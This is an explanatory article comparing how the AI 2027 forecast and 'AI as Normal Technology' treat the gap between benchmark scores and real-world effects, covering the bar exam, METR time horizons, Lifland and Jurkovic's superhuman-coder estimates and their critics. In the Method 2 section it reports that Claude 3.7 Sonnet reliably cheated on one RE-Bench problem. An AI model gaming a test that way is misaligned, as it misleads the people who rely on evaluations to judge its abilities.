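# How AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" treat the gap between benchmark scores and real-world effects

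## What gap are the two forecasts disagreeing about?

Two forecasts published in April 2025 agree that AI systems do better on tests than in ordinary use, but disagree about why, and so about how long the gap will last. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and reach superintelligence, an ability far beyond the best humans at nearly every mental task, by early 2028. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but to take decades to do so.

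The American bar exam, which most lawyers must pass to practise, shows the gap. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). That placed it around the 90th percentile of test-takers, up from about the 10th for the previous model, GPT-3.5. The higher score was not followed by lower fees at large American law firms, where the median partner charged $1,050 an hour in 2024, 5.1 percent more than the year before, according to Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026).

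The percentile reported for GPT-4 on the bar exam was too high. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) could get near the 90th percentile only by using score charts from a February sitting in Illinois, and most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. GPT-4 scored at about the 68th percentile compared with July test-takers and about the 62nd compared with first-timers. Among people who had passed, it was slightly below the median overall and at about the 15th percentile on the essays, arguably the part of the exam most like a lawyer's work.

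Even with the percentile corrected, the bar exam is a poor proxy for a lawyer's job. In slides for a World Bank talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes, "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day." Martínez points out that the exam covers general law rather than the law of any particular state, and that half of it is multiple choice. GPT-4 had also trained on so much text that the closed-book exam was in effect open-book. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the exam rewards remembering and applying facts, which is what language models do best.

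This worry is about *construct validity*, the technical term for whether a test measures what people take it to measure. A written driving test has good construct validity for knowledge of road signs but very little for parking skill.

### Two explanations for one fact

GPT-4's high score was followed by little change in the legal profession. One explanation is *measurement error*, where the test leaves out something the job needs and the AI lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a tool from Epic, a medical software company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors many false alarms. More enthusiasm among hospital staff wouldn't have helped, because the tool couldn't do what its test results suggested.

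The other explanation is *diffusion lag*, in which the AI can do the work but people and organisations have yet to put it to use. *Diffusion* is the slow social process by which a technology spreads and habits, workplaces and laws change to fit it. The standard example is factory electrification, which Narayanan and Kapoor take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly forty years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electricity did little for productivity. The dynamos worked, but the factories weren't designed for them. The gains arrived only when owners rebuilt their plants around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed people.

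Law has many barriers of this kind too. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70 percent of people sued by debt collectors in the United States lose because they never respond, even though many of the suits have no merit and responding is not complicated. A chatbot could plausibly help a lot of them. But states forbid anyone without a licence to practise law, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's advice counts, so a charity that offered such a tool would risk breaking the law. A more capable model would not solve that problem. Curl and colleagues also describe a case that fits neither explanation neatly, because the AI is capable and lawyers have adopted it. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI well, each can file more and better paperwork, and the client may pay as much as before for the same result. I would lean towards calling this a diffusion problem, since the remedy lies with courts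 and legislatures, but it shows that heavy use of AI does not always produce large effects.

Measurement error and diffusion lag would both produce high benchmark scores with small real-world effects, but they imply very different futures. If the cause is measurement error, larger effects depend on AI developers, and a lab that supplies the missing skill could see results soon afterwards. If the cause is diffusion lag, effects depend on how quickly everyone else adopts AI, so they would keep growing for years even if labs stopped improving their models, and faster progress in the labs would barely speed them up. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving an AI the whole job under realistic conditions, with a user who wants it to succeed. If it fails, that suggests measurement error, while a success that nobody copies suggests diffusion lag. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend roughly this experiment,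 and they say such studies usually find modest benefits, with AI helping professionals more than replacing them.

Both forecasts explain the gap by measurement and by diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor use the bar exam to illustrate the first and factories to illustrate the second. They emphasize diffusion more, because they say their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". *AI 2027* treats the gap mostly as a list of missing skills, each of which takes some number of months to acquire. Adoption matters less in its scenario because the most important customer is the company that built the AI. The blog Second Thoughts, in *Lab vs. Life*, contrasts the two by where AI advances. In *AI 2027* it advances in the relative isolation of a laboratory, while in "AI as Normal Technology" it can advance only through repeated contact with real use.

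### The two documents

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a forecast in 2021 of AI up to 2026 that held up well on the technology. He published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 with four co-authors: Alexander, a well-known blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", and they chose a detailed story because vague claims about the future are hard to check. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

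In AI 2027's scenario, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) improve steadily but remain unreliable through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and the resulting feedback loop produces superintelligence within about a year. The United States and China race each other, and AI automates most of the economy by about 2029. The scenario ends well or very badly depending on whether the leading developers slow down.

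Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton University, published "AI as Normal Technology" on 15 April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay offers an alternative to the view of AI as a potential superintelligence, and is meant as a description of present AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They argue that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology that changes society when people deploy it, and that little changes when a lab develops it. In their view, every stage between a new method and a changed economy has its own speed limit, so the large effects will take decades. They also argue that people and organisations can stay in control throughout, and that policy should help them do so. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean dull or predictable.

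The title *AI 2027* has caused a misunderstanding. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year (the *mode*) for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as good as top experts at almost all mental work. Their *medians*, the dates by which they gave it even odds of arriving, mostly fell later. The two can be far apart. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, splits 25 percent evenly between 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other 55 percent over the 2030s and beyond has a mode of 2027 and a median after 2029. According to the AI Futures Project, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the scenario "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". He said they kept the year because it was still Kokotajlo's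 mode and changing it would have been annoying.

The AI 2027 scenario has numerical forecasts behind it. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, far faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80 percent chance of a date between 2026 and some time after 2050 and a 10 percent chance of an earlier one. Narayanan and Kapoor give no such figures, saying that they describe the median outcome as they see it and have not tried to quantify probabilities. They do make some testable predictions, for example that AI will not meaningfully beat trained humans at forecasting events such as elections.

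Someone could believe both Lifland's forecast of 2030 and the forecast of decades in "AI as Normal Technology", because Lifland's date is for a capability inside one company and the decades are for effects across a whole society.

### What the tests measure

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The bar exam served as one for GPT-4. Two benchmarks from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, matter more for the dates in *AI 2027*. *HCAST* is a collection of software tasks that take a skilled person from a minute to 30 hours. In one that takes people about an hour, the AI must work out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. *RE-Bench* is harder and narrower. It consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a piece of code run faster, and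 human experts had up to eight hours on each. The score is continuous, so there is always room to do better. The median human expert scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight.

METR's best-known measure turns results like these into units of human time. AI's *time horizon* is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled human, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals on the tasks, ran AI models on the same ones, and fitted a curve to each model's results. In a slightly rearranged form the curve is

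p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human's time on the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t, which gives h divided by 4^(1/β). OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. The 80% horizons in the paper were four to six times shorter, which would put o3's somewhere between 18 and 28 minutes.

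METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, not how long an AI can work by itself, as people often assume. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day, rather than a longtime colleague.

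The measurements are rough as well. A METR note from January 2026 gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

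*Reliability* is how often a system succeeds at something it is able to do. An AI that drafts a sound contract half the time may still be useful to a lawyer who can spot the bad drafts quickly, but it is a liability if its contracts go out unread. In its note, METR says that some kinds of work need a success rate of 98 percent or more before automating them is worthwhile. It also says that it can't measure horizons at 99 percent reliability without far more tasks, around 300 very different ones for each band of task length.

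Scores also depend on *elicitation*, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. Martínez found that GPT-4 did better on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions when it was given worked examples and prompted to reason step by step. Testers can also give a model better tools or more time, or let it try several times and keep the best result. Careless elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so a test can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

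*Coding uplift*, how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it, is the measure closest to what an employer would want to know. If a job takes an engineer six hours alone and four with an AI, the uplift is 1.5. To calculate uplift from a time horizon, according to METR's note, researchers would also have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and writing code by hand. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the work that companies can automate, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, which take a person longer to sort out.

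## How does AI 2027 get from a benchmark score to a date?

The fast dates in AI 2027 depend on when a superhuman coder arrives, which Lifland and Jurkovic estimated by two methods. Both start from METR benchmark results from early 2025, count the months until an AI could do all of a top engineer's coding, and explicitly allow for tests being easier than the job. The AI 2027 team has since replaced these April 2025 methods with a model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), that puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later. The old calculation still matters because the scenario relied on it at publication and because it estimates the gap between tests and reality in months.

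### The milestone

To have a superhuman coder, a company must be able to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5 percent of its computing budget. The agents must be able to do tasks from any researcher's speciality and, on average, finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 500 research engineers would need to be able to run 15,000 agents, each finishing in 16 minutes a job that takes its best engineer eight hours.

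The speed is how quickly a system finishes the job, not how quickly it writes text. The definition covers writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiments are worth running. Lifland and Jurkovic call that judgement "research taste" and expect the first superhuman coder to be at least as good at it as the median researcher at a leading lab, but a system without it would still count. A separate forecast deals with how such a system would affect the pace of research.

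The date is for the company's internal systems. The forecast assumes that no war, pandemic or supply-chain failure disrupts AI development, and that neither governments nor the companies slow it down.

### Method 1: extending the time horizon

The first method extends METR's time-horizon trend to a target level. Its inputs are a starting point, a growth rate and the target.

The starting point is 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon that Kwa and colleagues measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Lifland chose 80% as a compromise between lower and higher success rates. If AI had the same spread of skills as a human workforce, he thinks a rate somewhat under 50% would be enough, because even good engineers fail some tasks within the time METR allots. But the AI systems of 2025 had uneven skills, and giving them ten times longer on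 a task they had failed rarely helped, which is a reason to require a rate above 90%.

Lifland and Jurkovic assume that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months, from 2019 to 2025, and 104 days using only models from 2024. The 4.5-month figure is a judgement between the long trend, which rests on more data, and the recent one, which is faster. Kwa and colleagues were more cautious, writing that extrapolating from the recent trend would not be robust. Their simple projection of the 50% horizon reached one month of work between late 2028 and early 2031.

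Lifland accounts for the gap between benchmarks and real work when he sets the time horizon an AI must reach. He thinks an AI would need a horizon of about six months on real work to automate the coding at an AI company, with an 80 percent range from one week to 12 years. He raises the requirement to ten years on HCAST because he expects a given horizon there to reflect much less ability than the same horizon on real work.

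Lifland has two reasons. First, HCAST tasks come with clear goals and automatic scoring, and he doubts that even very long tasks of that type would teach an AI to cope with vague goals and poor feedback. He guesses that this is the most important difference. Second, METR's human timings are slow. The people it timed were competent but not the best engineers in the world, and they were new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. Slow human times inflate the horizon of any AI that completes the same tasks. Lifland also lists points on the other side. Familiarity with the code should matter less on long projects, since there is time to acquire it, and some HCAST scoring is harsher than a real employer would be.

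The resulting factor of twenty is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Lifland's range for the HCAST requirement runs from one month to 1,200 years.

What that correction costs in time is easy to work out with Lifland's central values. The figures that follow are a reader's own arithmetic and not output from the model, and for now they leave out any allowance for AI speeding up research. The forecast counts in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year, so the start is 0.25 hours, six months is 1,000 hours and ten years is 20,000. The number of doublings needed is

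n = log₂(finish / start)

which is 12.0 for the real-work requirement and 16.3 for the HCAST one. At a constant 4.5 months each, 16.3 doublings take about 73 months. Stopping at 1,000 hours would have taken about 54, so the realism correction costs about 19 months.

Lifland gives constant doubling only a 45 percent chance. He gives another 45 percent to *superexponential* growth, where each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total is then a geometric series:

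months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This comes to about 37 months for the HCAST requirement and 32 for the real-work one, so the same correction adds only about 5 months. Once the horizon reaches 1,000 hours, each doubling takes little more than a month, so four more add little time. On this curve, any horizon, however long, is reached within 45 months, which critics have objected to. Lifland gives the remaining 10 percent probability to slowing growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the one before.

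| How the doubling time changes | Lifland's probability | Months to 1,000 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Cost of the realism correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 45% | 32 | 37 | 5 months |
| Constant at 4.5 months | 45% | 54 | 73 | 19 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 10% | 96 | 168 | 72 months |

So someone could accept Lifland's view of how unrealistic the tests are and conclude that this delays the superhuman coder by five months or by six years. In this method, the delay depends less on the size of the gap than on the shape of the curve used to project progress across it.

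One argument for superexponential growth is that the horizon doubled faster in 2024 than before, though this is based on few data points. The other is that, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can plan a month's work already has most of the skills that longer work needs. Lifland and Jurkovic admit that this may not carry over to AI, which had so far solved tasks more through knowledge than through general reasoning.

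Jurkovic, working with the same data, requires a horizon of only about a month and a half on HCAST, or roughly 250 hours. When METR scored its own human testers the way it scores AI models, their horizon was only about 90 minutes, because skilled people also fail long tasks. In Kwa and colleagues' data, professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. An AI might therefore outperform people at many coding jobs long before its measured horizon looks impressive. With Jurkovic's requirement, the total falls to about 45 months on constant doubling and 29 months on the accelerating curve. The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of about eighty, which is larger than Lifland's correction for realism.

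The method then adds about 4 months for making the AI thirty times faster and cheaper than the best engineer. This addition would be larger if METR's AI systems had not already been about five times faster than people and five to ten times cheaper on average. The method also subtracts about 1.2 months because companies have their best models before the public does. Lifland's total becomes roughly 76 months with constant doubling and 40 months on the accelerating curve. Counted from March 2025, those totals would mean July 2031 and July 2028.

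### Method 2: a benchmark and a list of gaps

Lifland trusts the second method more because it lists what the benchmark leaves out instead of raising the threshold to account for it. The method starts with five of RE-Bench's seven problems. Lifland and Jurkovic drop one that an AI can pass by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated.

AI 2027 first forecasts when an AI will *saturate* RE-Bench, meaning that it scores 1.5 at no more than a human's cost. It estimates that this score is about what the best human would get with eight hours per problem, and that it beats about 95 percent of actual human attempts. The best AI score in April 2025 was about 0.6, counting the best of several tries at each problem. An S-shaped curve through past scores reached 1.5 during 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic then widened the range by judgement, to September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland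 and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the problems. That was almost exactly the median forecast in a survey, but well below 1.5. Some strong models had no published score, so the true best may have been higher.

Saturation is only the first milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic expect an AI that reaches it to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, and Epoch AI describes RE-Bench problems as "clean", with good feedback and little work going on in parallel. The forecast therefore lists the gaps between a saturating AI and a superhuman coder. Each milestone keeps every earlier requirement and adds one more, so an AI has to cross the gaps in order. The gap sizes below are in months of progress at the 2024 rate, with 80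 percent ranges in brackets.

| Gap | What the AI must newly do | Lifland's median | Jurkovic's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) |
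| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that affect one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies do | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) |
| Cost and speed | Reach the thirty-fold targets | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) |
| Other | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) |
| Sum of the medians | | about 43 | about 33 |

FutureSearch, a forecasting firm whose forecasters also took part, gave medians that add up to about 75 months.

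The time-horizon gap is the largest, at 18 months, even though the AI already matches the best humans on eight-hour problems. RE-Bench scores are averages, and Lifland guesses that an AI could average 1.5 while matching the best human on only about 60 percent of eight-hour tasks. Requiring 80 percent instead cuts the horizon by a factor of about 3.5, to roughly two and a half hours. The milestone requires around 90 hours, taking the middle of Lifland's range. Getting there takes about five doublings, which at roughly three months each by then comes to 15 months. His simulated median is 18 months because it also covers cases where growth speeds up or slows down.

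The evidence behind the other gaps varies a lot. Lifland based his estimate of the cost and speed gap on the falling price of AI, which the research group Epoch had found to drop between 9-fold and 900-fold a year for the same performance. In December 2025 he added a note saying that this was a mistake and that he should have considered speed and the number of copies instead of speed and cost. The corrected calculation gives 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data, compared with the 6.9 months he had used.

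### How they estimated one gap: feedback loops

The feedback-loop gap is closest to what people usually mean when they call a benchmark unrealistic. On RE-Bench an AI can check its score at any time, while an engineer at work often can't tell whether a change has helped until much later, if ever.

Jurkovic estimated this gap in two ways. One starts from how much better AI does on a RE-Bench problem when it can make several attempts and keep the best. Jurkovic put that advantage at 4 to 8 months of progress and guessed that it accounts for about a third of the gap, which makes the whole gap 12 to 24 months. An AI that could already do very long projects in huge codebases would have closed about half of the gap.

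The other estimate comes from Kwa and colleagues' comparison of clean and messy tasks. They checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features that real work tends to have, such as a novel situation, limited resources or a need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by roughly 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length.

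Jurkovic turned this into a delay by measuring how much earlier AI had done as well on the cleaner tasks as it later did on the messier ones. For tasks under an hour, the best result on the messier half was about 60 percent, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. A version of GPT-4 had beaten that on the cleaner half in November 2023, a lag of 15 months. For tasks over an hour, OpenAI's o1 reached about 10 percent on the messier half in December 2024, and GPT-4o had beaten that on the cleaner half in May 2024, a lag of 7 months. Jurkovic thought the longer tasks were more representative and settled on a median delay of 3 months, less than either lag, with a range extending to 18 months.

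The lag is only limited evidence about the gap. The 7-month figure depends on a success rate of one in ten, so low that a few lucky runs could change it. The messier tasks were not very messy, since all of them were scored automatically, whereas the milestone is about work that has no automatic score. Kwa and colleagues did find AI improving at about the same pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, which supports the method. On tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in each half from 2023 onwards. If messy work trails clean work by a steady interval, it is reasonable to treat realism as a fixed number of extra months. The researchers also note that they could detect only large differences in pace, and that progress might still be meaningfully slower on the full range of work an engineer does.

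Lifland's estimate relied more on intuition. He multiplied three rough ranges with help from OpenAI's o3-mini and got 0.8 to 45 months. It seemed to him that once an AI can do difficult long projects with feedback, doing vague ones is not much harder. He widened the range because checkable benchmarks had repeatedly improved faster than he expected, while he saw "some corresponding real-world impact but less than I would have expected". That worry is very close to the starting point of "AI as Normal Technology", and the model represents it as a long upper tail on one of seven gaps.

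### Why 43 months is not the answer

The model's median is higher than the sum of the medians in the table, which is about 43 months for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. This is because each gap has a lopsided distribution. Lifland's feedback-loop gap, for example, could be 5 months shorter than its median or 39 months longer and still fall within his 80 percent range. When several such gaps are added, one or two usually turn out to be long, which raises the median of the total.

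For example, suppose two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 3 or 9 months. Each has a median of 3 months, so the medians add up to 6. The nine possible totals are 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18, so the median total is 10 months.

This effect disappears if the gaps always turn out long or short together, because then they all take their median values at the same time. Lifland and Jurkovic assume a weaker link, a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that if one of these skills is hard for an AI, the others probably will be too. Their simulation repeatedly draws a value for every gap, adds up each set of values, and takes the median of the totals.

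### How AI shortens the wait

The table's months are also months of progress at the 2024 rate, not calendar months. Lifland and Jurkovic expect progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. They assume that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI help speeds up only the algorithmic half.

By the time an AI saturates RE-Bench, they expect algorithmic progress to be 5 to 60 percent faster than in 2024. When the superhuman coder arrives, Lifland expects it to be 8.5 times as fast and Jurkovic 5.5 times. In between, the multiplier climbs along an exponential curve:

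v = 1 + (v₀ − 1) × ((v₁ − 1) / (v₀ − 1))^f

Here v₀ and v₁ are the multipliers at the beginning and end, and f is the fraction of the distance that AI has covered. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, it should be 1.87 at the halfway point. But the code left out the subtraction and addition of 1 by mistake, so it gave 3.06. The authors reported this bug in December 2025 and estimated that it shifted the median date by about 9 months.

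With a starting multiplier of 1.17, the middle of the 5-to-60 percent range, the 43-month total from Lifland's medians shrinks to about 26 calendar months under the intended formula and about 22 under the one actually used. These figures are again a reader's arithmetic, which averages the algorithm multiplier with an unchanged rate for computing power. If RE-Bench saturates around the end of 2026, near the middle of Lifland's range, adding 22 months gives late 2028, close to his published median of December 2028 for this method. The match is partly luck, since the rough sum ignores the skewed distributions.

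AI 2027 forecasts the fastest progress at the end of the path, where it makes most of its allowances for realism. The six gaps after time horizon add up to 24.5 months at the 2024 rate, but on the calculation above they take only about 9 calendar months. Similarly, in Method 1 the speed-ups roughly halve every total, which cuts the 19-month realism correction to about 10 months. The forecast therefore includes the difference between tests and work, but assumes AI will close much of it itself, at a speed that depends on AI already being very useful in real research.

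### The published dates

In May 2025 Lifland revised both models after feedback, which made his medians 18 months later for Method 1 and 15 months later for Method 2. The brackets again show 80 percent ranges.

| Forecast | April 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Method 1 (time horizon) | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) |
| Lifland, Method 2 (gaps) | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) |
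| Jurkovic, Method 1 | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | no update |
| Jurkovic, Method 2 | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | no update |
| Lifland, all things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | no update |
| Jurkovic, all things considered | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | no update |

The "all things considered" rows give the models' dates after adjustment by hand for influences the models leave out, such as geopolitics and the wider economy. The adjustments made both forecasters' dates later than those from their own April models.

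The biggest change in May concerned diminishing returns to research. Lifland now assumed that each doubling of all the research effort ever spent yields the same amount of progress, so each additional unit of effort adds less. This added 13 months to Method 1 and 8 to Method 2. He also replaced an even chance that the horizon's doublings speed up from the start with a chance that rises as the horizon grows. That added 5 months to Method 1 and took one off Method 2.

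The ranges are very wide and extend much further into the future than the medians suggest. This is partly because Lifland and Jurkovic assume that growth in computing power will halve from 2029, as companies find it hard to keep raising their spending, and that growth in the number of human researchers will slow if the superhuman coder hasn't arrived by about 2028. Progress would therefore be slower after the early dates had passed. The most likely single year was still 2027 in Lifland's updated Method 1, while 2027 and 2028 were about tied in his updated Method 2.

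### Adoption lag

Lifland and Jurkovic mention the delay between having an AI and putting it to use only once in the write-up. In their summary of Method 2, they say that after adding up the gaps they will add "other potential slowdowns (e.g. adoption lag)". They give figures for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, and for companies' head start on the public, but none for adoption lag, so it is in effect zero.

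Assuming zero adoption delay is defensible for the superhuman coder itself. The definition covers what the company *could* run on 5 percent of its computers, and a company doesn't have to reorganise anything to meet it. But the speed-ups along the way happen only if the company's researchers change how they work each time a better model appears. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that a 50 percent gain in researchers' productivity might mean only a 15 percent gain in algorithmic progress, but they attribute the loss to limited computing power rather than to habits, training or trust. If an AI company took even half a year to get full use out of each new model, the later gaps would close more slowly than calculated, and the forecast doesn't account for that.

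## Which steps in that calculation have critics rejected?

Critics have disputed almost every step between METR's benchmarks and the predicted date of a superhuman coder. Two objections move that date by years. The first is that Lifland and Jurkovic made the gaps between tests and real work too small, and the second is that they had no good reason to expect time horizons to grow faster and faster. Most of the other objections concern mistakes that move the date by a few months or less, or are arguments for a wider range of dates.

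### FutureSearch: the same method with bigger gaps

FutureSearch's forecasters used the gap method but got later dates than Lifland did. Their median for the superhuman coder was January 2032 within the model and November 2033 once they allowed for things outside it, while Lifland's were December 2028 and 2030. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch calls the method clever and says his team roughly agreed with the others about when AI would saturate RE-Bench. His team disagreed with them about what an AI at that level still couldn't do.

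| Gap (median, in months at the 2024 rate) | Lifland | FutureSearch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 18 | 12.7 | −5.3 |
| Engineering complexity | 3 | 11 | +8.0 |
| Feedback loops | 6 | 18.3 | +12.3 |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Specialisation | 1.7 | 2.4 | +0.7 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 | +6.6 |
| Other | 5.5 | 14.7 | +9.2 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 74.6 | +32.1 |

Almost 31 of the 32 months come from five rows that describe how real work differs from a test: complexity, feedback loops, parallel projects, specialisation and "other". The time-horizon row and the cost row nearly cancel each other out. FutureSearch expected AI to reach month-long coding tasks sooner than Lifland did, so it was more optimistic about the one skill that benchmarks track well.

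On complexity, Lifland and Jurkovic assume that the amount of code an AI can handle doubles at a steady pace, much as its time horizon does. Schwarz thinks that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 is a different kind of task from the small changes that trend is based on. AI developers might need to train models on artificial examples of good large changes, which could take a long time to produce. In the appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, FutureSearch adds that finding and fixing a bug in a large program may be harder than writing a new program of the same size.

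The biggest disagreement was over feedback loops. Developers train current systems on ratings from people or from models that imitate people, or on automatic checks of the code, and a vague project offers few of these. In the RE-Bench study, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about 3 times. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting the starting settings and checking again. At work, agents would also have to deal with dozens of colleagues whose wishes conflict, change and often go unstated.

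Schwarz also has a rough intuition that if a task takes a person six months, building an AI that can do it can hardly take much less, because people need about that long to write example solutions or check the AI's attempts. Taken literally, this means the gap is at least six months, which is already Lifland's median. The other twelve months must come from the arguments about training and colleagues.

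Lifland's best answer is in a comment that the blogger Steve Newman quotes in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Lifland argues that long coding projects are already vague, and that nobody can automatically check whether the first month of a six-month project went well. An AI that completes such projects must therefore have learned to work without much feedback, so there is little need for a separate gap. But if that is right, the difficulty of working without much feedback becomes part of the time-horizon gap, which Lifland measures with a trend based on automatically scored tasks.

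Schwarz's main candidate for "other" is communication. Even on a narrow job, such as making one piece of code run faster, a team of agents has to decide what to try first, divide the work and combine the results. FutureSearch expected the price of AI output to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic used about fiftyfold. FutureSearch's 13.5 months falls between the two figures in Lifland's correction of December 2025.

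The 32 months don't translate directly into calendar time. With Lifland's assumptions about AI speeding up research, FutureSearch's 75 months shrink to between 38 and 46, only 16 to 20 more than his own total. A moderate disagreement about realism still produces published dates 37 months apart, partly because the model slows the growth of computing power and research staff from about 2028, and more of a forecast with bigger gaps falls in that slower period.

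### The curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model's code and write-up. The main target was the accelerating curve, to which Lifland had given a 45 percent chance. On that curve each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so all of them together, however many, take no more than 45 months. Solving for the horizon t months after the start gives

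horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where the exponent is log 2 divided by log 0.9. The horizon is about two hours after one year, 38 hours after two years and five working years after three. After three and a half years it is nearly 7,000 working years. At 45 months, which is December 2028 counting from March 2025, it becomes infinite, and after that the formula has no meaning.

The date therefore hardly depends on how capable a superhuman coder has to be or on where AI starts. Lifland's requirement of ten years on HCAST takes 37 months to reach, and a requirement of a trillion years would take about 45. If AI had started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the ten-year requirement would also take about 45 months. One reader who ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds still found the most likely date for a superhuman coder in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

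titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves that titotal drew with different assumptions put the superhuman coder anywhere from within a year to never. Lifland said that the slower of the two fitted curves felt less plausible to him, but his team agreed that many lines fit the data.

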